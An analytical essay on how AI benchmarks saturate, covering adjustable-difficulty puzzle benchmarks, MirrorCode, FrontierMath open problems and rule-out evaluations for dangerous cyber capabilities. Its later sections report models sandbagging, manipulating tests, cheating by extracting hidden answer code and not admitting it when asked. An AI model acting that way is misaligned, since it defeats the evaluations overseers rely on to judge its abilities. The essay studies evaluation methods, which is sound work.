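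Adding questions of the same difficulty doesn't move the 10% and 90% points, but it keeps the benchmark useful for longer near the top. With 1,000 questions, a model that scores 99.1% can be placed as precisely as a model that scores 90% on 100 questions. The two models are 12 points apart, so ten times as many questions give the designer about ten more months to rank models. This only works if far fewer than 1% of the answer keys are wrong. Before FrontierMath was corrected, adding questions with the same share of errors would have made scores more precise, but the errors would still have limited how high a model could score.

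Scores can measure ability much less precisely near the top. On the curve for Tier 4, a score of 50% fixes a model's ability to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% fixes it only to within about 4 points, or more than three months of progress. The true difference in precision is probably smaller, because the calculation assumes equal noise at every score and real scores vary less near the top.

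### When a benchmark saturates early

A benchmark also loses margin before release, because models keep improving while the designer builds it. If the best model scores 10% on the first draft of a benchmark like ARC-AGI and the designer needs six months to finish it, the best model at release should score about 33%. By then, a third of the 18 months the benchmark was expected to last has passed.

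On Epoch's podcast, Anson Ho asked whether AI systems might soon saturate benchmarks before their designers could finish them. Burnham advised publishing a few of the hardest questions first. If models solve them, the designer can change her plans before spending months on the rest. Tom Adamczewski, who develops benchmarks at Epoch, added that several people can often write questions in parallel, and he guessed that AI tools already make his own work about twice as fast.

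Burnham also argued that "a saturated benchmark is not a problem", even if models reach 100% on the day of release, because the result replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. The calculation supports him if the designer kept the scores from her first trials. Four months of progress at the usual rate should take a model from 10% to about 23% on a benchmark like ARC-AGI. A rise from 10% to 95% would mean that its ability on those tasks grew about five times as fast as usual, which is useful to know when planning the next benchmark.

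If a benchmark's first score is 100%, the designer learns that the best model is above the benchmark's level, but not how far above or when it got there. The score also can't show whether next year's model is better. Burnham's argument is therefore stronger for a small benchmark that took a few weeks to make than for one like FrontierMath, which its designers hoped would track progress for years.

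## Raising the difficulty as solvers improve, and using unsolved problems

A designer who can't predict how fast models will improve may choose not to fix the difficulty. If a program generates her instances, she can make larger ones whenever the current ones become easy, as cryptographers do with keys. She then reports the largest size a model can handle instead of a score. Or she can collect unsolved problems, where years of failed human attempts are evidence of difficulty.

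### Reporting a size instead of a score

The first approach needs a generator with a difficulty parameter n, a verifier and a target accuracy, for example 50%. The designer then follows four steps:

1. Generate a batch of new instances at size n.
2. Let the model attempt them, and mark the answers with the verifier.
3. Raise n if the model solves more than half of them, and lower n if it solves fewer.
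4. Repeat until accuracy is close to 50%, and report that n.

Suppose a model solves 62% of the instances at n = 30 and 38% at n = 40. Its reading, the size at which it solves half the instances, is about 35. With 90 instances at each size, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 5 percentage points. Accuracy falls by 2.4 points for each unit of n, so the reading is uncertain by about two units. If next year's model has a reading of 60, the two readings are comparable as long as the generator, the time limit and the permitted tools haven't changed.

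Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of this type, *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (NPPC), which generates instances of 25 NP-complete problems, such as 3-SAT, the travelling salesperson problem and packing items into bins. The generator ensures that every instance has a solution, and the model has to produce one because it could guess a yes-or-no answer. An earlier benchmark, NPHardEval, had only three NP-complete problems and a finite stock of instances that its designers replaced from time to time. It also included problems that a model with a programming tool can solve quickly, and others whose answers nobody knows how to check quickly.

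Yang and colleagues tested ten models from early 2025 or before on 12 of the problems, at ten levels of difficulty. On 3-SAT, most of the commercial models solved at least 80% of instances at the easy end but almost none at level 10, where the strongest model, DeepSeek-R1, solved 15% or less. Results on the other problems were similar. The main exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved more than half of the level 10 instances of one problem, where the task is to find a short text that contains every text in a given list. Those instances were more than 50,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).

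Yang and colleagues conclude that current models have not "crushed" NPPC, but this follows largely from how they drew the scale. Experts chose the parameters, and the team then calibrated the levels so that models solve more than 90% of instances at level 1 and fewer than 10% at level 10. They describe the calibration as a check that doesn't affect how the instances are made. But a scale that ends where these ten models fail can't show how later models will do. NPPC does let its designer add a level 11 with hardly any work.

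The benchmark doesn't give a single scale, because the ranking of the models changed from problem to problem and Yang and colleagues found no common rule for setting the difficulty levels. A model therefore has up to 25 results, one for each problem. In theory, one family of puzzles would be enough, since a program can translate any NP-complete problem into any other.

A low result also doesn't prove that the model had reached the limit of its computing power. As instances got harder, the stronger models' reasoning got longer and then shorter. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes stopped searching and gave what it called "an educated guess", or looked for patterns in the example solution in its instructions, which was for a different instance.

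### Letting a model set the difficulty

Many tasks have several parameters instead of a single n to raise. In *Automating Benchmark Design*, Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2025) have a language model choose the parameter values. One of their tasks is to track particles that move and rotate on a square board, and its difficulty depends on the board's size and the number and types of moves.

In BeTaL, the user chooses a target model and the accuracy it should reach. A second model, the designer, proposes parameter values for a program that generates problems and computes their answers. The target model attempts the problems, and the designer uses a summary of the results to propose new values. After ten rounds, BeTaL keeps the values that brought the target model's accuracy closest to the chosen level.

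Dsouza and colleagues had GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 design benchmarks on which o4-mini would reach an accuracy of 25%, 50%, 75% or 90%. On three tasks, the finished benchmarks missed the target by 5 to 13 percentage points on average. If a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope missed a 50% target by 13 points, its difficulty would be off by less than three points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about two months of progress, which is close enough for most purposes.

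The case for using a language model at all is weaker. Dsouza and colleagues report that BeTaL came two to four times closer to the target than other methods. But with GPT-5 as the designer model, the best alternative on each task missed the target by only 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as BeTaL did. One of these alternatives tried random values and then varied the ones that had worked. The team repeated each experiment three times, and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

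Retuning also hides progress, because if a designer adjusts the benchmark every year so that the best model scores 50%, the top score never changes. She can't report n instead, because a larger board with fewer moves may be harder or easier than the old combination. To track progress, she would have to keep some old instances in each new version and use them to link the scores, as Ho and colleagues did with overlapping tests.

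### What a thousandfold gain looks like

If the work needed to solve an instance grows without limit as n rises, every model fails at some size, so in that sense an adjustable benchmark can't saturate. But the more slowly the largest solvable n rises as models improve, the less it shows about their progress. The table gives the new largest n for a solver that could handle n = 50 before its effective computing power grew a thousandfold.

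| How the work grows with n | Reading before | Reading after |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles with each step | 50 | 60 |
| In proportion to n³ | 50 | 500 |
| In proportion to n | 50 | 50,000 |

The first row describes problems like Hen's factoring formulas, where each added bit roughly doubled the running time. If solvers improve by three doublings a year, the reading rises from 50 to only 53, which people could easily mistake for no progress. The designer can recover some precision by testing many instances and reporting fractions of a step. However, a laboratory that uses ten times as much computing on the test gains 3.3 steps, more than a year of progress. Small differences in test conditions can therefore hide real differences between models.

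She could choose a family from the second row, which responds more strongly, but she would then need instances ten times as large after a thousandfold gain. These would soon become too long for a model to read. The work also grows slowly enough that an ordinary program can solve large instances, which matters if models are allowed to write programs.

### Training on the same generator

Developers can also train models on a public generator with an automatic verifier, just as they can on invented puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI. Dsouza and colleagues adapted their approach from methods for training AI systems on tasks of suitable difficulty, so a developer could train a model with much the same loop that a designer uses to test it.

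A benchmark can become easy even if it generates fresh instances. In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) present a generator with more than 10^15 possible instances of each task. They calculate that a training set of up to 10^12 texts would contain a given instance with a probability below one in a thousand. This rules out memorising the answers, but a model can still learn a method that works on every instance.

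The main question for an adjustable benchmark is whether such a method still works on larger problems. *OMEGA*, a 2025 study by Yiyou Sun, Nouha Dziri and colleagues, trained models of the Qwen family on generated mathematics problems and tested them on harder problems of the same kind. The models improved notably on these, much less on problems that combined several skills, and hardly at all on problems that needed a new approach. If this holds more widely, training on a public generator would raise a model's benchmark score more than its general reasoning ability.

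Yang and colleagues also cite studies in which training on NP-complete puzzles improved models' reasoning on other tasks, and they expect puzzle generators and training methods to keep driving improvements in each other. A rising score may therefore reflect practice on the puzzles, better reasoning or both. A designer could separate the two by keeping a few families of puzzles private and comparing scores on them with scores on the public ones. Results on NPPC's Bandwidth problem may give some idea of what this comparison would show. All ten models did about equally well on it, and Yang and colleagues suggest that none of them was familiar with it.

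### Calling a standard algorithm

The models tested on NPPC had to answer without tools. Yang and colleagues chose NP-complete problems partly because nobody knows a fast algorithm for them, which should keep them hard even for a model that can run programs. But this only concerns how the work grows with the size of the problem, and the instances in NPPC are small. In one that DeepSeek-R1 failed to solve, the model had to choose a limited number of points from a network of 40 so that every link touched at least one of them. An ordinary search program does this in well under a second. A model that recognises the problem and runs such a program can solve far larger instances without reasoning any better.

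BeyondBench uses conventional solvers to find all the correct answers to its hard instances, so a model with tools could solve any of them the same way. The benchmark has 44 kinds of task, from simple sums to 3-SAT and Sudoku. Without tools, accuracy on the hardest group fell by 16.8% for GPT-5, 28.1% for GPT-5-mini and 47.6% for GPT-5-nano. The smallest model depended on tools the most, so tool use probably hid much of the difference in reasoning between the three.

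Forbidding tools creates another problem, because writing out every step can exceed the model's output limit. Srivastava and colleagues therefore estimate how many tokens an instance needs and reduce the instance size n by a fifth at a time until the estimate is at most 85% of the model's limit. This avoids marking a truncated answer as a failure of reasoning. But models with different limits may face different sizes, so their accuracies aren't directly comparable.

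### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A well-known dispute in 2025 concerned what failure at large sizes means. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that can be made larger step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.

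The models did well on small puzzles but failed completely beyond a certain size. Near that point they wrote shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help much. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had a fundamental limit and did not reliably carry out exact procedures.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply by Alex Lawsen that listed the model Claude Opus as first author, argued that the models had run into output limits and could write a short program that printed the moves for 15 disks. It also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. The puzzle is to ferry pairs of people across a river under certain restrictions, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The Apple team had counted these as failures. Lawsen later said that he had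 meant the reply partly as a joke and that it contained errors.

The objection about impossible puzzles is sound, but output limits explain only part of the result. Srivastava and colleagues estimate that each move takes about 12 tokens. At that rate, Apple's limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the 4,095 moves needed for 12 disks, but not the 8,191 needed for 13. The models failed on puzzles well below that size. They also needed tokens for reasoning, but they had been using fewer for this as the puzzles grew.

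In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then repeated two of the experiments. Models still failed the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could give their moves in small portions. But they solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when the puzzles had a solution. A solution for 100 pairs is very long but repetitive, so a puzzle's size is a poor measure of its difficulty if the solver can repeat a pattern.

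A sudden collapse doesn't require a limit on reasoning either. Suppose a model makes each move correctly with a fixed probability and one mistake spoils the solution. The table gives its chance of finishing without a mistake.

| Disks | Moves | One error in 500 moves | One error in 5,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 60% | 95% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 13% | 81% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0.03% | 44% |

The first model seems to start failing abruptly between 8 and 12 disks, although it is no more likely to make an error on the last move than on the first. Reducing its error rate tenfold lets it solve puzzles with only 3.3 more disks. This calculation doesn't explain why real models wrote shorter reasoning, but it accounts for the shape of the curve that drew the most attention.

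Elliot Meyerson and colleagues showed how much error correction matters in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025). They solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning. Each call gave the model the current position and the general strategy, and the model returned one move. The software repeated the call for each move until one answer was three votes ahead of the others, discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted.

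The voting works because the model rarely repeats the same error. If it is wrong 0.2% of the time and its errors are independent, a wrong move gets three votes ahead of the correct one about eight times in a billion. Over a million moves, the chance of any mistake is less than 1%. Without voting, a run of that length would almost certainly contain a mistake.

Going from 8 disks to 20 multiplies the number of moves by about 4,000, or 12 bits. Meyerson and colleagues achieved this increase with the software around the model, and they supplied the strategy themselves. The number of disks a system can solve therefore mostly measures how reliably it carries out known steps. That is useful to know, especially for systems that work unattended for days, but testing whether a model can find the strategy requires a different benchmark.

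### MirrorCode

In software, benchmarks can scale up tasks that people actually do. Epoch AI and METR released MirrorCode in June 2026. In each task, a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can read the documentation, run the original any number of times, and use ordinary programming tools. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests. The 25 programs range from small utilities to interpreters and code checkers.

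This design avoids several of the problems with puzzles. Each task is known to be possible because somebody has already written the program. Models are meant to write code, so doing so gives them no unfair advantage. To prevent them from copying or storing answers, Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests and runs the finished code in a separate environment without the original program. In a trial where models were told to cheat, none succeeded.

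The difficulty parameter is the size of the original program. Tom Adamczewski, who led the work, said on Epoch AI's podcast that he wanted tasks whose difficulty a designer could "crank up", from utilities of ten lines to the tens of millions of lines in the Linux kernel. Models had saturated many of the project's early tasks before the benchmark was released, although he had expected it to be very hard. When he recorded the podcast, the largest program that a model had definitely rebuilt had about 16,000 lines, and models had not yet finished the hardest programs, including Apple's configuration language Pkl.

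By the time of the release, models had passed that limit. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, gives Pkl's size as 61,000 lines and quotes the MirrorCode paper as listing it among the programs Claude Opus 4.7 had rebuilt. Models had produced a perfect version of 17 of the 25 programs at least once, and a version of another four that passed more than 99% of the tests. But The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that no model solved any of the large tasks. The two accounts probably apply different pass marks. The best versions of gotree, a biology toolkit that Epoch AI treats as rebuilt, passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so they aren't full solutions under the strict rule.

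Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score at release, 56%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 32%. The best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. For its regular leaderboard, Epoch AI has since dropped the small programs and raised the budget per attempt to 10 billion tokens, from 1 billion for most programs in the original study. These changes apply the adjustable procedure by hand, and as usual, the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones.

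Size is a rough guide to difficulty here as well. According to Clark, the original of one target has 87,000 lines of code but only selects and reorders columns of a table. The hardest programs for models were a Python code checker, a mathematics package and a library for authenticating email. A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) objected that most of the programs are collections of standard functions, which a model can write one at a time. If so, MirrorCode partly measures persistence, as the Tower of Hanoi does. The reader's description fits a toolkit with many separate commands better than an interpreter, whose parts depend on one another.

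Models have probably also seen the original code in training, since the programs are open source. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild others that they had memorised. It concludes that memorisation may have contributed to the results but didn't dominate them.

The time and money needed for testing limit how far anyone can raise the difficulty. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild gotree, which has about 16,000 lines. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. If time and cost grew in proportion to the number of lines, one attempt at a program of 10 million lines would cost about $157,000 and take a year, by which time the model would be out of date. One attempt at one of the current large programs already took 19 days and cost $2,600.

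### Problems that nobody has solved

An unsolved problem is already beyond what anyone has achieved, so the designer doesn't need to raise the difficulty, but she does need a way to recognise a solution. In January 2026, Epoch AI began a benchmark of such problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes them as research questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, unlike the Tier 4 problems, which had known answers and lasted fourteen months.

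The solution to each problem is a concrete object that is hard to find but easy to check. One problem asks for a curve of a certain type with a point that has a special property, and a verifier program can test any proposed curve. Epoch AI sells access to these verifiers to pay for new problems, and so far OpenAI is the only buyer. A developer with the verifier can test candidates before submitting one, but this matters much less than it would on an ordinary test, because a correct object solves the problem however it was found. The verifier still has to be correct, as with any other benchmark.

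The first solution by an AI system came in a category that Epoch AI labels "Moderately Interesting". It settled a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had failed to prove it then and in several later attempts. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, Brian had judged in advance that a solution would be publishable in a standard specialist journal, and he planned to write it up. Experts can estimate how valuable a solution would be, but they can't say how hard it will be to find. Two mathematicians failed to solve this problem over several years, so it isn't trivial, but nobody recorded how many hours they spent on it, and other people may hardly have tried it.

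Most open problems ask for a proof rather than an object, so they don't fit this format. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 such problems on 1 September. They come from the many that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind when he died in 1996. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose ones that he considered significant and that were still open in August 2026. The model must prove or disprove a statement written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. It gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

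In September, models solved two of the 68 problems under these conditions, or five counting all of Epoch AI's attempts. Epoch AI (2026) also lists every solution, whether or not AI was involved. That list, which carries a note dated 29 October 2026, has 17 entries. After at least thirty years unsolved, a quarter of the problems were therefore solved within a few months of the benchmark's release.

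The 17 solutions show that a problem's age is poor evidence of a large margin, although they are not a benchmark score, because some may have come from people or relied on unlimited budgets. Erdős posed so many problems that some received little attention. Recent failures by AI systems may be stronger evidence. People had been trying these systems on his problems throughout 2026, and those attempts had not solved the problems still open in August. In that respect the set resembles one built by model filtering, but without the wrong answer keys.

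### What unsolved problems cost the designer

A benchmark with so few items and such low scores can't rank models well. If one model solves two of the 68 problems, its underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.4% and 10%. Suppose another model solves the same two and three more. If the two models were equally good, each problem solved by only one of them would be equally likely to have been solved by either, so all three would favour the same model a quarter of the time. The three extra solutions are therefore weak evidence that the second model is better, even though each is a mathematical result in its own right.

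The designer also doesn't know the highest possible score. In Open Problems, the object a problem asks for may not exist, in which case no solver can submit it. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, if someone proves that the object doesn't exist, Epoch AI marks the problem as solved by AI if an AI system did most of the work on the proof, and otherwise removes the problem. The Erdős set has less of this risk because a model can also disprove the statement, but some statements may have neither a proof nor a disproof, and others may have only proofs too long for anyone to find. A model that stops at 40% may therefore have reached the limit of its ability or the highest score the set allows. With weakened ciphers, lowering the difficulty would help the designer find out which, but most of these problems have no parameter to lower.

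Lean removes most errors in marking, but the problem can still be stated wrongly. If the version in Lean is slightly weaker than the question mathematicians had in mind, a model can prove it and leave the real problem open. Somebody who understands the mathematics has to compare the two, as with Anthropic's proofs about lattices. Epoch AI decided against using Lean for Open Problems partly because it wanted to include questions that are hard to express in Lean.

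Each problem can also be used only until it is solved, because later models may learn the published solution in training. Epoch AI notes that the models it had evaluated by 29 October had knowledge cutoffs no later than June 2026, before the first solution. The next generation of models will have later cutoffs, and only 51 of the 68 problems will still be unsolved for them.

The designer can add new problems, but that is harder than raising n. Greg Burnham, who reviews the proposals for Open Problems, said on the podcast that the bottleneck is thinking of suitable problems. A problem has to be unsolved, interesting and checkable by a program. He had asked AI systems for suggestions and wasn't impressed by what they found.

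## What a model's failure can show in a safety decision

Before releasing a model, a developer may need to show that it can't do something dangerous, such as break into a well-defended computer network. The developer can't let the model try this on a real company, so it uses a *rule-out evaluation* instead. It gives the model a hard but harmless test and, if the model fails, infers that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

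### What the inference assumes

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) lays out this reasoning for cyberattacks as an "inability argument", together with ways in which it can go wrong. The argument needs four premises:

1. The test is easier than the real harm.
2. The testers' *elicitation* was adequate, meaning that their prompts, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning brought out the model's full ability.
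3. The model did not deliberately hold back.
4. No model that relies on this test result will cross the danger threshold before the next test.

If a test were harder than causing the harm, a model could fail it and still be dangerous. The test must also depend on the ability needed to cause the harm. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. The model failed to complete the test, but it got stuck in the part that consists of ordinary office computing. AISI therefore cautions in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the failure doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad at attacking industrial systems.

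Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that testers put as much effort into elicitation as a motivated bad actor would. It also concedes that there is no clear stopping point, because further improvement is always possible. *Frontier Lag* (2026) says that without a description of the elicitation, a claim about a model's ability is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

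Deliberate underperformance is called *sandbagging*. *Safety case template for frontier AI* treats it as hypothetical and recommends fine-tuning as a check, because a model could keep hiding an ability despite this training only if it had made a sudden, large jump in ability. Sandbagging has since become harder to dismiss. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns that AI systems may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests. An open refusal can also mislead testers, as nearly happened when Mythos at first declined to work on AES.

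### How much margin the argument needs

The last premise turns the question into one about margins. The model's measured ability has to be far enough below the threshold to allow for progress before the next test and for better elicitation:

margin needed = growth between tests × allowance for better elicitation.

Suppose time horizons double every four months and the developer tests every six months. Horizons then grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.83, between tests. If the developer assumes that better elicitation could lengthen the horizon fourfold, it needs a total margin of about 11.3 times. To stay below a threshold of ten-hour tasks, the model must therefore have a measured horizon below about 53 minutes.

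| Months between tests | Elicitation allowance | Margin needed | Highest acceptable horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (every model tested before use) | 4-fold | 4-fold | 150 minutes |
| 3 | 4-fold | 6.7-fold | 89 minutes |
| 6 | 4-fold | 11.3-fold | 53 minutes |
| 6 | 7-fold | 19.8-fold | 30 minutes |
| 12 | 4-fold | 32-fold | 19 minutes |

Testing every model before anyone uses it removes the need for the growth term, but not for the elicitation allowance, because people may find better ways to use a model after its release.

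The margin also creates a long period in which the test is inconclusive. Going from 53 minutes to ten hours takes 3.5 doublings, or 14 months of progress. During that time the developer can no longer argue that the model is safely below the threshold, but has no evidence that the model has reached it. A more cautious margin makes this period longer.

The calculation also uses a horizon at which the model succeeds half the time, but an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only a much lower success rate. A model that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, attempts with a budget of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so 20 attempts would cost about $200. The developer should therefore set the threshold at the lowest success rate that would be dangerous.

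### How large elicitation gains can be

The fourfold allowance is an assumption, but AISI has measured part of what it covers, the gain from giving a model more compute. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, testers raised the limit per task from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. At the current frontier, the 80% time horizon on cyber tasks rose sevenfold, from roughly 2 hours to 14. One recent model's horizon rose sixfold, from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. A fourfold allowance would have been too small in both cases, even before counting gains from better prompts, tools or fine-tuning.

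A low token limit distorts results most on long tasks, which matter most when ruling out a capability. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first and makes the model look unable to do them. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's cyber suite were solved only after the limit was raised past 10 million tokens.

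The budget also affects the estimated growth rate, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, cyber horizons doubled every 67 to 91 days at the small budget and every 40 to 50 days at the large one. At the faster rate, they would grow 13- to 24-fold in six months. With the same fourfold allowance, staying below a ten-hour threshold would require a measured horizon below 6 to 12 minutes. These rates come from a few models released over about a year and tested only on narrow cyber tasks, so a developer shouldn't apply them to other fields without evidence. The horizons also depend partly on expert estimates of how long tasks take people, because AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks.

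More computing doesn't always help. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that gains are largest on tasks where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. These tasks include cyberattacks, which makes evaluators' work harder.

Testers can look for the missing ability by raising the budget until the score levels off. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a plateau may come from a limit on turns or time rather than from the model, so testers have to relax those limits too. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each equal gain requires twice as large a budget increase as the one before. Testers who stop while the curve is still rising can't rule out an ability,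 because they have measured a lower bound and need an upper bound.

### METR's suite reaches its limit

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, and only five of them take people 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Suppose a model attempts each of the five once and fails them all. If the five are a random sample of such tasks, the model's true success rate could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. Sixty failures in a row would lower that limit to about 5%.

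In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon and obtained three incompatible results. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. On one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon varied by a factor of more than 20 depending on how METR scored the cheating attempts. The last column of the table applies the 11.3-fold margin to each estimate and gives the shortest tasks that METR could have ruled out, in 40-hour working weeks.

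| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Shortest tasks ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 3 weeks |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 20 weeks |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Over 76 weeks |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for ranking models. It is the least cautious choice for ruling out a capability, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success errs toward overstating ability, since stealing an answer may take much less skill than finding it. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR called none of the three resulting figures robust. The problem extends beyond this model, as every model that AISI has tested for cheating attempted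 it, and the models didn't reliably admit it when asked.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of earlier models. The inference is reasonable for a model that continues the trend, but it would fail for one that departs sharply from it. Readers can't check the unpublished scores. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, and METR advises against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

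Adding longer tasks would be slow and expensive. Having two people each attempt 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work and extend the suite's range by only one doubling, or four months of progress. According to one April 2026 forecast, if progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier would be able to rule out dangerous abilities.

### The simulated network attack

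AISI's network test, The Last Ones, stopped being useful for ruling out capabilities with a single model release. The model has to take over a simulated corporate network in 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance. AISI estimates that the whole task would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

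Slightly different test conditions could have hidden this result. No model has finished the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a limit of 10 million would have produced ten failures. If the model's true chance of success was 30%, a test with five attempts instead of ten would have had about a one-in-six chance of recording only failures. The average number of steps completed was a better warning than the number of complete attacks, because it showed earlier models getting about halfway. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* had already reported that performance rose steadily with computing power, with no sign of a plateau.

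The simulated network is easier to attack than many real ones because nobody defends it and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. This made earlier failures reassuring, since a model that couldn't take over an undefended network was unlikely to take over a defended one. But Mythos Preview's success under these conditions shows only that it can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them.

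The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later solved Cooling Tower too, again in three of ten attempts. AISI is now building networks with active defences, which should stay unsolved for longer but are also closer to the real harm. A model that fails on a defended network may be only slightly less capable than a dangerous one, so the designer gains time partly by giving up some safety margin.

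### When OpenAI could not rule out Critical

OpenAI classifies dangerous abilities as High or Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for its unreleased model Astra. It tightened security and paused internal work that didn't meet the new requirements, without waiting for a final finding.

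OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported the finding 25 days later. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Worried that the model had seen the flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. On this test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both.

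These last results are much stronger evidence than any benchmark score, because they are close to examples of the ability that OpenAI's definition describes. In early August, OpenAI had claimed only that its tests could no longer show that Astra lacked the ability.

### Buffers and retesting in developers' policies

Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, called for testing every three months and a sixfold margin, or "scaling buffer", between the scale of the models tested and the scale at which danger was expected. According to Anthropic (2026), the company reported in October 2024 that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer and that its methods couldn't predict one with confidence. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation, such as having the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. Anthropic extended the testing interval to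 six months to avoid rushed work. At today's doubling time of four months, that change alone raises the margin needed by a factor of 1.7.

By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed release under existing safeguards if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In February 2026, the company replaced this approach with a Risk Report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It must also publish such an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic says it can't yet specify which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and asks developers for a "strong argument" that the risk is low. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy committed the company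 to pausing if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. In the current version, commitments to delay depend partly on what competitors are doing.

Another developer's policy retains a "safety buffer". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its promise to test more often or change the alert threshold if progress makes the buffer inadequate, but criticises the policy for not explaining how the developer accounts for later improvements or checks that the buffer is wide enough. Without that explanation, outsiders can't tell how large an improvement the buffer allows for.

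OpenAI combines automated tests that it can repeat often with less frequent, more thorough ones. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that models now improve more often, sometimes without a major new training run. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework also treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound. Frequent testing reduces the growth term in the margin, but it doesn't reduce the elicitation allowance if the automated tests use small budgets.

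### What developers use instead

When developers can't rule out an ability, they can assume the model has it and add safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release at the High level, and during development as well at the Critical level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. This approach takes more resources than a passed test. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

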